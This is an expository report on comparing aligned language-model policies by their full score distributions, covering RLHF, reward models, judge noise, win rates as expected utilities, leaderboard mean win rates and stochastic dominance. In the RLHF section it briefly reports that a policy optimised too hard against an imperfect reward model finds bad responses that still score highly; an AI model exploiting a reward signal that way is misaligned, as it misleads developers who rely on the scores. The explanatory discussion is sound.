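# Comparing aligned AI policies by their whole outcome distributions

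## Policies, scores and outcome distributions

Comparing AI policies by their outcome distributions means looking at how often each one produces good, mediocre and terrible responses, as well as how well it does on average. The tools for this come mostly from economics and statistics, where people have long compared distributions of investment returns or national incomes that differ in shape as well as in average. The best known tool is stochastic dominance. Researchers have started to apply these tools to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models are usually compared by the average score of their answers or by how often their answers beat another model's. Both measures reduce a distribution to one number, so a model can lead on either and still give worse answers in its worst cases.

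### Policies and preference training

Given a prompt, a language model assigns probabilities to possible responses, and the user sees one response drawn from them. Researchers call this mapping from prompts to probabilities a policy and write it π(y|x), the probability of response y given prompt x. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use "language model" and "policy" interchangeably for a map from prompts to probability distributions over responses. By this definition, the same model before and after extra training counts as two policies.

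An aligned policy has had extra training to bring its responses closer to what people want. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, people write good answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Second, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. The reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a numerical score. Third, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its responses get higher scores. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, because a policy optimized too hard against an imperfect reward model finds bad responses that still get high scores.

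One variant, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons. Others use a language model instead of people to make the comparisons or, in mathematics and coding, use a program to check whether the answer is right.

The final stage of the standard recipe maximises expected reward, averaged over prompts and responses, minus the penalty. A policy that is steadily decent can have the same expected reward as one that is mostly brilliant and occasionally awful. Liu and colleagues list guarantees stronger than improvement on average among the field's open problems.

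### Where scores come from

A score is a number that an instrument, such as a reward model, gives to a response, with higher meaning better. Most reward models are based on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the formula puts the chance that a person prefers the first at 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change its predictions.

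Another instrument is a judge, a language model instructed to grade a response (from 1 to 10, say) or pick the better of two. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) objects that a judge which returns a single verdict discards information about how much people disagree. If 80% of people would prefer one response and 20% the other, the judge picks the majority's favourite, just as it would if everyone agreed.

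Judges also add noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, shuffling the order of the answers. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. When the same judges graded the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so they often picked a winner between answers they had graded almost the same. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, and both judges are old models, so an ordinary evaluation with a current judge is probably more consistent.

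Harm classifiers score only how harmful a response is. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses OpenAI's Moderation API, which gives a response a score between 0 and 1 in each of 13 categories, such as harassment or instructions for self-harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. The overall harm of a response is its highest score in any category, so a response must score low in all of them to count as safe. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a language-model classifier that gives the assistant's message a numeric risk score. Higher scores are worse on both scales, so anyone comparing policies on them has to reverse the scores first.

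### From one policy to a distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a policy produces a distribution of scores. One draws a prompt from a stated population, draws a response from the policy, and scores it. The policy's outcome distribution is how often each score occurs over many repetitions. (The paper uses costs, where lower is better, but the procedure is the same.) The definition includes the population of prompts, so the same policy has different distributions for homework questions and requests for medical advice.

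Take an invented policy, five prompts and two responses to each, with a judge grading from 0 to 10:

| Prompt | One response | Another response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |

Scores differ between rows of the table because some prompts are harder than others, and within a row because the policy draws a fresh response each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates these two sources using the standard identity that total variance equals the variance of the prompts' averages plus the average variance within a prompt. (Variance is the mean squared distance from the average.) Here the prompts contribute 3.74 and the sampling of responses contributes 1.30, so the variance of all ten scores is 5.04.

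How the variance divides between repeated sampling and wording depends on what one measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models ten wordings of a request for uses for a plastic bottle, and collected 100 responses to each wording from each model. Repeated sampling from the same model with the same wording accounted for 11% of the variance in the originality of the ideas and 34% of the variance in their number. The wording accounted for 36% and 4%, respectively. Most of the rest came from the choice of model. All ten prompts asked for the same thing, so different questions would presumably spread the scores further.

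Developers can reduce the randomness of the draw by lowering a setting called temperature, but this doesn't remove all variation. Haase and colleagues point out that even at temperature zero, the way graphics processors divide up the arithmetic can make the output differ from run to run. Lowering the temperature can also shift variation from between answers to the same question to between questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example where a model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of questions. The expected scores of the questions then have a variance of 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every question becomes a certain pass or a certain fail, and the variance triples to 1/4.

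### Four ways to read ten scores

Sorted from worst to best, the invented policy's scores are 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 10.

Their mean, which is the policy's mean reward on this sample, is 64/10 = 6.4.

A win rate measures how often a policy outscores a baseline, a fixed policy that others are compared with. Suppose the baseline scores 6 on every prompt, and the invented policy scores higher on five prompts, the same on two and lower on three. If a tie counts as half a win, the invented policy's win rate is (5 + 1)/10, or 60%. This figure doesn't reflect the size of the differences in score.

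The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, keeps all the information that those two numbers omit, except which score belonged to which prompt. For each threshold on the horizontal axis, the height of the curve is the proportion of scores at or below it. At 5 the height is 0.3, because three of the ten scores are 5 or lower. The curve stays at 0 until the worst score, rises by a tenth at 2, 4 and 5 and by two tenths at 6 and at 7, and reaches 1 at 10. A flat stretch, like the one between 2 and 4, means that no response scored in that range. Newcomers often misread the direction. A lower curve indicates a better policy, because the height measures the proportion of outcomes that are no better than the threshold.

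The quantile function is the CDF with the axes swapped. *Related Distributions*, part of NIST's online statistics handbook, calls it the "percent point function". For a proportion p between 0 and 1, it returns the score that marks off the worst share p of outcomes, or more exactly, the smallest score at which the CDF has reached p. At p = 0.3 that is 5, and at p = 0.9 it is 9. For a list of ten scores, the graph is the sorted list drawn as a staircase, from worst on the left to best on the right, with each score one tenth wide. A higher curve is better at every p. The area under the staircase is the mean, 6.4.

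### When two distributions differ in shape

Now add a rival policy, B, and call the original one A. The table gives both quantile functions, tenth by tenth.

| Proportion p | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Policy B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

B also averages 6.4 and has a 60% win rate against the baseline that always scores 6, so A and B tie on the usual measures. But A is the better choice for someone who wants a slogan and will throw away nine drafts to get one good one, while B is better for someone asking how much of a medicine to give a child. Chittepu and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a medical deployment, where almost no harmful output may be tolerable, and a general assistant, where a looser trade-off can be acceptable.

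Real models differ in this way too. *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 31 questions about Saudi dialect and culture. Graders added points for each correct element of an answer and subtracted points for errors, with no floor, so a seriously misleading answer could score below zero. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 nearly tied on average, at 52.6% and 50.7%. GPT-5.6 had the higher median (61.5% against 54.2%) and the higher best score. But its standard deviation was about twice Gemini's, and its worst answer scored −44.8%, compared with −6.2% for Gemini's worst. Each model answered each question only once, so it is unclear how much of the −44.8% was bad luck. Still, a company accountable for its chatbot's worst replies would have a reason to choose Gemini 3.7 despite its lower average.

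When two distributions differ in shape, we need to know which comparisons we can defend to people who weigh good and bad outcomes differently. A person who cares mainly about disasters and a person who cares mainly about the best case will disagree about A and B, and no calculation will make them agree. But both would agree that a policy C is better than B if it scored one point more at every position in the table. The dominance orders are attempts to find every comparison on which all members of a broader or narrower class of people would agree, and to leave the others open.

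### Pass or fail

The problem disappears when there are only two possible outcomes. Suppose a coding task scores 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it does not. The mean score is then the pass rate, and it determines the entire distribution. Wang gives the variance as the pass rate times the failure rate. Between 0 and 1 the CDF equals the failure rate, so the policy with the higher pass rate has a lower CDF there and an equal CDF everywhere else. Every dominance order therefore ranks the two policies the same way the mean does. Win rates also give the same ranking, as Sriraman and Block observe. A policy that passes 80% of the time wins 55% of independent comparisons against a baseline that passes 70% of the time, with ties counting half, and each additional percentage point in its pass rate adds half a percentage point to its win rate.

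Sometimes, though, an outcome is pass-or-fail only because someone chose to record it that way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compared the safety of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. In one part of the study, people rated responses from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and the researchers counted a 2 or a 3 as a pass. GPT-5 Thinking passed 90% of the time and o3 85%, a modest difference, but GPT-5 Thinking received the lowest rating half as often as o3.

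Yuan and colleagues used an automated grader to sort unsafe responses to 620 prompts related to biological risk by how much harm they could do. The grader put 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses in the top two of four severity levels, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. These models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the researchers also trained a pair of models that differed only in safety training. On the biological prompts, the pair had matching rates of safe responses, but one model's unsafe responses were less harmful.

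## What mean reward and win rate measure

Mean reward and win rate are both expected utilities. To compute an expected utility, one gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, called its utility, and averages those numbers over the outcome distribution. For mean reward, the utility of a response is its score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write mean reward for a single prompt x as J(π; x) = E[r*(x, y)], the average true reward r* of the responses y that the policy π draws. Every point counts the same wherever it falls on the scale, so going from 0 to 1 is worth as much as going from 6 to 7. A certain 6 is therefore worth as much as a coin flip between 0 and 12.

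Win rate has a utility function too, although its definition mentions only contests between responses.

### The utility function behind a win rate

Let X be the score of a response from the policy, let B be the score of an independent response from the baseline, and suppose for now that ties never happen. If the policy's score is x, the policy wins whenever the baseline's score is below x. The probability of that is F_B(x), where F_B is the baseline's CDF. Averaging over the possible values of X gives

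P(X > B) = E[P(B < X | X)] = E[F_B(X)].

So the utility of a response is the share of the baseline's responses that it beats. If ties are possible and count as half a win, the same argument shows that the utility of x is the midpoint between P(B < x) and P(B ≤ x). Sriraman and Block prove this version and call the function the mid-CDF.

For an example, take policies A and B from the previous section, with B as the baseline. B's ten scores were 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8, which give this utility function:

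| Score | 4 or less | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1 |

The utilities of A's ten scores add up to 5.15, so A's win rate against B is 51.5%, even though both policies average 6.4. Reducing a score from 7 to 6 lowers its utility by 0.25, because many of B's scores are 6 or 7. Reducing a score from 5 to 2 lowers its utility by only 0.15, and reducing it from 4 to 2 doesn't change it.

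Statisticians used win rates long before language models existed. *The Success-Odds* (Brunner, 2020) traces them to the Mann–Whitney test of 1947, which compares two groups by how often a member of one outscores a member of the other, and traces the practice of counting a tie as half a win to a 1955 paper by Putter. Brunner shows why this practice matters with an example in which two treatments have five measurements each and the first wins 68% of comparisons. Rounding the measurements coarsely turns 64% of the comparisons into ties. If ties count as half, the win rate is still 68% (Brunner chose the numbers so that it would be). But the ratio of wins to losses, which ignores ties, rises from about 2 to infinity because no losses remain. Judges that grade in whole numbers produce many ties, so anyone reading a win rate should check how the evaluator counted them.

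### One utility function for each prompt

Evaluators usually compare two policies' responses to the same prompt. The identity then holds prompt by prompt, and the overall win rate is the average over prompts:

win rate = E_x[ E_y[ F_B,x(r(x, y)) ] ].

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and F_B,x is the CDF of the baseline's scores on that prompt alone (or the mid-CDF, if there are ties). The two models generate their responses separately, so the draws are independent once the prompt is fixed. *InfAlign* (2024), which presents a method for training models with their later use in mind, calls this per-prompt utility the calibrated reward.

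Pooling the scores from all prompts can give a different win rate than comparing them prompt by prompt. Suppose a policy scores 3 on a hard prompt and 9 on an easy one, and the baseline scores 2 and 8. The policy wins both paired comparisons, so its win rate is 100%. If we instead draw a score at random from each pool, the policy's 3 is sometimes compared with the baseline's 8 and loses, so the win rate is 75%. In the paired comparison, a 3 wins on the hard prompt but would lose on the easy one.

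Some benchmarks store a single baseline response for each prompt. The utility function for that prompt is then a step function that equals 0 below the stored response's score, 1/2 at that score, and 1 above it. If the judge's preferences are probabilistic, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the step becomes a smooth curve between 0 and 1.

### Three policies

The rest of this report uses three example policies. S is steady and always scores 6. R is risky, scoring 7 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. M is a milder version of R, scoring 7 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise. The win rates below use independent draws and count a tie as half a win.

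| Policy | Mean | Against S | Against R | Against M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 6 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| R | 5.6 | 80% | 50% | 42.5% |
| M | 6.65 | 95% | 57.5% | 50% |

M beats R outright when M scores 7 and R scores 0, which happens 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of the time. It loses outright 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of the time. The other 77% of comparisons are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives M a win rate of 19 + 77/2 = 57.5%. An evaluator who excluded ties would report a win rate of 83%.

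M has the highest mean reward and win rate, but the two measures rank R and S differently. R beats S in four comparisons out of five, but S has the higher mean because R usually wins by one point and occasionally loses by six.

Win rates against one fixed baseline give each policy a single number, so ranking policies by these win rates can't produce a cycle, though cycles can appear when the opponent changes from one comparison to the next.

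The choice of baseline still matters a great deal, because a new baseline means a new utility function. A constant baseline acts as a pass mark. Against a baseline that always scores 5, S wins 100% of the time, M 95% and R 80%, so S goes from last place to first. Against one that always scores 6, S always ties, and against one that always scores 8, all three policies win 0%. Brunner makes the same point about dice, noting that comparing every die with one common die prevents cycles, but a different common die could give a different result.

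### A disaster costs one loss

If R's and M's bad responses scored −1,000 instead of 0, R's mean would fall from 5.6 to −194.4 and M's from 6.65 to −43.35, while S's would stay at 6. The win rates in the table would not change, because a response that scored 0 already lost to every 6 and every 7, and each loss counts the same whatever the margin.

Each response contributes between 0 and 1 to the win rate, which is an average, so changing one response in a thousand can move a policy's win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. This limit is the same whether the new response is a clumsy paragraph or working instructions for a weapon. Similarly, a brilliant answer raises the win rate no more than one that is slightly better than the baseline's.

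Sriraman and Block prove how much the two measures can differ. For any method that uses a reward model to choose among a policy's responses, they construct a case where the reward model orders almost every pair of responses correctly, yet the chosen responses fall arbitrarily far short of a better policy's in mean true reward. In this case, the reward model gives the same top score to a group of responses, a few of which are worthless, and the method has no way to avoid those few. Misjudging a few responses barely affects the ordering of pairs, but multiplying the true rewards by a large enough number makes the loss in mean reward arbitrarily large.

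This difference affects which methods researchers recommend. Best-of-N, a popular technique, draws N responses and returns the one a reward model scores highest. Huang and colleagues judged it by mean reward, found it suboptimal, and proposed a more complicated variant. Sriraman and Block later proved that best-of-N is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if N is chosen well. They explain that the earlier argument against it relied on rare responses with very high rewards, which hardly affect a win rate.

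Mean reward is not necessarily the better measure. Its fall from 6.65 to −43.35 is only as meaningful as the number −1,000, and Sriraman and Block doubt that such numbers mean anything when people have only compared responses in pairs. But someone who does know that a response is a hundred times worse than an ordinary failure can't express that in a win rate.

### The normal-distribution formula

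If both policies' scores follow normal distributions (bell curves), the win rate depends only on their means and standard deviations. The difference between two independent normal scores is also normal. Its mean is the difference of the means and its variance is the sum of the variances, so

win rate = Φ( (μ_X − μ_B) / √(σ_X² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution.

Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, calculate win rates with this formula instead of counting wins. They trained five small models on three collections of text and scored each model's responses to 200 prompts before and after reinforcement learning. For one model writing children's stories, the mean reward rose from −4.28 to −2.92 and the standard deviation fell from 4.14 to 3.48. The gain of about 1.36 is a quarter of the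 combined spread of 5.41, which gives a win rate of 59.9%. A second model, also writing children's stories, gained only 0.72, but its scores varied less, so its win rate was almost the same, 59.7%.

The formula assumes that the two scores are independent. When both responses answer the same prompt, its difficulty often affects both scores, so the difference between them varies less. For instance, if the first model's scores before and after training had a correlation of 0.5, the paired win rate would be about 64%.

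The formula also implies that a policy with a higher mean than the baseline can raise its win rate by becoming more consistent, while one with a lower mean can raise it by becoming more erratic. One of the models that Haque and colleagues trained got worse, with a win rate of 39.9% against its earlier self. Doubling the standard deviation of its new scores without changing their mean would have raised that to about 43.5%.

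The formula can fail badly on outcome distributions with a rare disaster, because they are far from normal. R has a mean of 5.6 and a standard deviation of 2.8, so the formula gives it a 44% win rate against S, but the true rate is 80%. The formula always gives the policy with the higher mean a win rate above 50%, so it can't identify R as the more frequent winner. For M against S, the formula gives 66%, or 41% if the 0 is replaced with −1,000, although M wins 95% of the time in both cases.

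### Mean win rates on leaderboards

Leaderboards that cover many tasks often report a different quantity, called "mean win rate". The best-known example is HELM, a family of benchmarks from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) defines mean win rate as how often a model obtains a better score than another model, averaged across tasks. Each score is a model's overall result on a task, so a model with 81% accuracy gets a full win over one with 80%, and the mean win rate doesn't show how much individual responses vary.

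HELM uses win rate for a good reason. Some of its tasks are scored by the share of exact matches and others by overlap with a reference text, and averaging numbers in different units makes little sense. Counting wins avoids this problem. As *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) points out, it amounts to a Borda count, a voting method in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets a point for each candidate ranked below it. Here the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates.

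But the other models on the leaderboard now act as the baseline, so every new entry changes the utility function. Take two strong models, X and Y, and two weak ones:

| Task | X | Y | Weak model 1 | Weak model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 79 | 40 | 41 |
| 2 | 80 | 79 | 40 | 41 |
| 3 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 61 |

With only X and Y entered, X wins two of the three tasks and leads by 67% to 33%. When the weak models join, X wins six of its nine comparisons and Y wins seven, so Y takes the lead even though neither X nor Y has changed. When Liang and colleagues introduced the leaderboard, they warned that a mean win rate has no meaning apart from the models being compared.

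HELM has since moved away from mean win rate. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026), the HELM Capabilities leaderboard used mean scores in 2025 because mean win rate depends on which models are compared and is sensitive to small differences in task scores. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also reports mean scores.

But Gordienko and colleagues found an advantage to using mean win rate. They asked how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on directly, raising its score on each to a perfect 1, for it to top a leaderboard. On an exam benchmark with 57 subjects, the median model needed 16 subjects when the leaderboard used the mean and 44.5 when it used mean win rate. On a reasoning benchmark with 24 tasks, the figures were 13 and 22. A large gain on a few tasks can raise a mean considerably, but the most a task can contribute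 to mean win rate is a win over every other model. This cap hides disasters, but it also limits what a developer can gain by cheating on a few tasks.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) shows how the cap can distort a ranking. It compared 12 models on a single score that combined eight automatic measures of how well each response followed its instructions. Flan-T5, an older Google model, came sixth by mean win rate but close to last in the rankings that used the whole distribution of scores. Its worst responses were the worst of any model in the comparison, but mean win rate counted them as ordinary losses.

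## First-order stochastic dominance

Policies M and R each score either 7 or 0, and M scores 0 less often. Anyone who prefers higher scores would therefore choose M, whether they regard a 0 as a catastrophe or a nuisance. First-order stochastic dominance extends this kind of comparison to outcome distributions of any shape.

### Four definitions

Let X and Y be two policies, with F_X and F_Y the CDFs of their scores. Y dominates X if any one of these conditions holds, and if one holds, they all do:

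1. Y's CDF is nowhere higher than X's: F_Y(t) ≤ F_X(t) for every threshold t. Wherever one sets the bar, Y is no more likely than X to finish at or below it.
2. Y's quantile function is nowhere lower than X's. Y's worst outcome is at least as good as X's worst, its median is at least as good as X's median, and so on at every rank.
3. Y has at least as high an expected utility for every increasing utility function u: E[u(Y)] ≥ E[u(X)].
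4. One can match Y's outcomes one to one with X's so that Y does at least as well in every pair.

Here, an "increasing" function is one that never falls, so it may have flat stretches. Two policies with identical distributions dominate each other under these definitions. Strict dominance excludes this case by also requiring Y's CDF to be lower somewhere.

*Some indices to measure departures from stochastic order* (Del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán, 2018) illustrates the idea with the heights of 20 men and 20 women. If we pair the men and women in no particular order, some of the women are taller than the men they are paired with. If we instead sort each group by height and pair them in that order, starting with the shortest man and the shortest woman, the man is taller in every pair. The men's heights therefore dominate the women's, even though many of the women are taller than many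 of the men.

### Why the definitions agree

If Y's CDF never rises above X's, then Y's quantile function never drops below X's, because a quantile function is a CDF with the axes swapped.

The matching pairs outcomes of equal rank. With ten scores from each policy, one sorts both lists and pairs them in order. For distributions in general, one draws a number p at random between 0 and 1 and evaluates both quantile functions at p. Each policy's scores keep their usual frequencies, and Y's score is never lower.

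An increasing utility function gives Y's outcome at least as much utility as X's in every such pair, so Y's average utility is at least as high as X's. Pairing the outcomes differently wouldn't change either average, so the inequality depends only on the two distributions.

We still need to derive the CDF inequality from the expected-utility inequality. For any threshold t, the utility function that equals 0 for scores up to t and 1 for scores above t has expected value 1 − F(t), the probability of scoring above t. If Y's expected utility under this function is at least as high as X's, then F_Y(t) ≤ F_X(t). The same argument works for every t.

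This last step also explains why dominance is hard to achieve. The people who prefer higher scores to lower ones include some who care only whether a response scores above a particular threshold. If the two CDFs cross, some of these people will prefer X and others Y.

### Origins

*Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) traces stochastic dominance to Mann and Whitney's 1947 paper, which is also the source of the test behind win rates. In *Ordered Families of Distributions*, Lehmann (1955) compared several ways to formalize the intuition that a random quantity tends to grow as its parameter grows. Del Barrio and colleagues credit Lehmann with remarking that the quantile definition is more intuitive than the usual CDF definition.

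Economists came to the idea through choices between gambles. Quirk and Saposnik (1962) connected it with utility theory in *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions*, and Hadar and Russell (1969) developed it in *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*. It appealed to economists because they rarely know anyone's utility function but can usually assume that people prefer more money to less. According to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, forms of the idea go back to 1932, but it was not used extensively in economics, finance and other fields until 1969–1970.

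Machine learning researchers began using first-order stochastic dominance much later. Cen and colleagues still called applications scarce in 2024. One reason they gave was that dominance leaves many pairs of policies unranked, so there may be no policy that dominates all the others.

### M, R and S

The table gives the CDFs of the three example policies.

| Threshold | S | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|
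| From 0 to just under 6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| From 6 to just under 7 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 7 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

M's CDF is never higher than R's, so M dominates R. In 100 typical responses from each, R has 80 sevens and 20 zeros, while M has 95 sevens and 5 zeros. We can match 80 of M's sevens with R's sevens, M's other 15 sevens with 15 of R's zeros, and M's 5 zeros with R's remaining zeros. M does better in 15 pairs and equally well in the rest.

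S is incomparable with both. It always scores 6, so its CDF is lower than theirs below 6 and higher between 6 and 7. Someone who needs a score of at least 5 would choose S, and someone who needs at least 6.5 would choose M.

M has a higher mean than S and wins 95% of their comparisons, but it doesn't dominate S, because one in twenty of M's responses scores 0. M still wouldn't dominate S if only one in a million did, because a policy can't dominate S if its worst possible outcome is worse than S's.

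Comparing the extremes is a quick way to rule out dominance. If one policy has both the higher maximum score and the lower minimum score, neither dominates the other. This was the case for GPT-5.6's and Gemini 3.7's answers to the questions about Saudi dialect. The means provide another check. As *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, the score itself is one of the increasing utility functions, so a dominant policy can't have the lower mean.

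Unlike the mean, dominance doesn't depend on how bad a 0 is. If every 0 became −1,000, M would still dominate R, and S would still be incomparable with both. Del Barrio and colleagues note that no rescaling changes dominance if it keeps the scores in the same order.

Dominance is rare among normal distributions. One dominates another only if their standard deviations are exactly equal and its mean is at least as high. If the standard deviations differ, the wider distribution is worse at the bottom and better at the top. Haque and colleagues trained small models to write children's stories, and one of them had a higher mean reward and more consistent scores after training. If its scores were exactly normal, the trained model would be better at every rank except roughly the top 2%, where the untrained model would be better. Neither would then dominate the other, though few people would hesitate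 to choose the trained one.

### What dominance implies about win rates

A policy's win rate against a baseline is its expected utility when the utility function is the baseline's mid-CDF, which never falls as the score rises. So if Y dominates X and the draws are independent, Y's win rate is at least as high as X's against any baseline. M, for instance, has a higher win rate than R against each of the three example policies.

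Conversely, a policy that does at least as well as X against every possible baseline dominates X, because constant baselines act as pass marks, and the win rates against them at every level determine the whole CDF. If changing the baseline reverses the order of two policies, as changing it from a constant 5 to a constant 6 does for S and M, the policies are incomparable.

Now let X itself be the baseline. By symmetry, X's win rate against an independent copy of itself is 50%, so a policy that dominates X must win at least 50% of the time. Statisticians call this weaker relation stochastic precedence: X precedes Y if Y wins at least half of their contests. (Definitions differ slightly. Lebedev (2024), in *Meta-intransitive Systems of Independent Random Variables and Fractals*, requires Y to win strictly more often than it loses.)

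Precedence doesn't imply dominance. R beats S 80% of the time but doesn't dominate it. Even if R scored 7 in 99.9% of cases, and so won 99.9% of the time, it still wouldn't dominate. Del Barrio and colleagues give an example with two normal distributions, one with a mean of 116 and a standard deviation of 20, and the other with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The first wins about 76% of independent comparisons but is worse at roughly the lowest 5% of ranks. For independent draws, a win rate proves dominance only if it is 100%, because then even the winner's worst outcome is at least as good as the loser's best.

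A high win rate is therefore poor evidence of dominance, and a modest win rate is no evidence against dominance. M dominates R but wins only 57.5% of the time. If M scored 7 with probability 0.81 instead of 0.95, it would still dominate R but win only 50.5% of the time.

### When both policies answer the same prompts

The 50% guarantee requires independent draws, so it can fail in paired comparisons. Here are two policies that always give the same response to a given prompt:

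| Prompt | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.1 | Y, by 2.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 | X, by 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | X, by 0.9 |

Y's scores in increasing order are 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, and X's are 1, 2 and 3. Y's score is 0.1 higher at every rank, so Y dominates X. If we draw a score at random from each list, Y's is higher in six of the nine possible pairs, or 67%. But if we compare their scores on the same prompt, X's is higher two times out of three.

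The proof of the guarantee used one utility function for every prompt, but a paired comparison uses a separate one for each prompt. Y's score of 2.1 would beat X's score on prompts 1 and 2, but Y gets it on prompt 3, where X scores 3.

More prompts make the conflict worse. Suppose X scores 1 on the first prompt, 2 on the second and so on up to 100, while Y scores 100.1 on the first prompt and 0.9 less than X on each of the others. Y is again ahead by 0.1 at every rank, but X wins on 99 of the 100 prompts. *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* (De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino, 2013) uses a continuous version of this shift to show that a dominant variable's chance of winning can be arbitrarily small. It also proves that, for a given pattern of dependence between two variables, the dominant one's chance of at least matching the other is lowest when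 the two distributions are identical.

One variable can win more paired comparisons than another even when their distributions are identical. In an example from *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting* (Montes, Miranda and colleagues, 2015), two variables take the values 0, 0.5 and 1 with the same frequencies, but one wins 30% of the paired comparisons and the other 20%, with the rest tied.

Montes and colleagues also list conditions under which the guarantee holds, including when the two variables are independent and when they always rise and fall together. For policies, rising and falling together would mean that both policies' scores put the prompts in the same order of difficulty. Matching by prompt is then the same as matching by rank, so the dominant policy never scores lower on any prompt. Real models are probably closer to this than to the shifted example, since a question that one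 model gets wrong is often one that others get wrong too. But two models trained on different material can fail on quite different questions, and an evaluator who has paired scores can check whether they do.

Medical statisticians call this conflict Hand's paradox. *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) explains that comparing randomly chosen patients can favour one treatment while comparing each patient's own outcomes under both treatments favours the other. Ruling this out requires a strong assumption, such as that the treatment changes every patient's outcome by the same amount. *Who's Winning?* (2026) points out that researchers generally can't estimate the within-patient win rate from a trial, because they see each patient's outcome under only one of the treatments. Evaluators of language models can avoid this problem by giving both policies the same prompt.

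### Are prompts interchangeable?

First-order dominance considers how often each score occurs but ignores which prompt received it. Whether X or Y is the better policy in the three-prompt example depends on whether it is acceptable to ignore that information.

If a score is worth the same on every prompt, and what matters is the total value of the responses, then Y is better. Moving from X to Y raises the score on prompt 1 from 1 to 3.1 and lowers the other two scores from 2 to 1.1 and from 3 to 2.1. The two drops cover separate parts of the scale, and the rise from 1 to 3.1 covers both parts, so no increasing utility function can make the losses add up to more than the gain. X wins on two of the three prompts, but that isn't a reason to prefer X for anyone who values scores this way. A user about to send one of the three prompts, chosen at random, should want Y to answer it.

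A company choosing one policy for a large stream of anonymous requests is roughly in this position if its test prompts are a fair sample of the stream and its grading scale means the same thing throughout. This can go wrong in several ways.

The scale may shift between prompts. A Bradley–Terry reward model only has to predict choices between responses to the same prompt, so it could add 10 to every score on prompt 1 alone and predict just as well. X would then score 11, 2 and 3, and Y would score 13.1, 1.1 and 2.1. Y's worst score is now lower than X's, so Y no longer dominates X, even though the responses are the same. X still wins two of the three paired comparisons. Scores like these can be safely compared only within a prompt.

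The stakes may differ between prompts. If prompt 1 asks for a limerick and prompt 2 asks about a drug dose, a drop from 2 to 1.1 on the drug question can matter more than any improvement in the limerick. Each prompt then needs its own utility function, and an argument based on a single utility function no longer applies.

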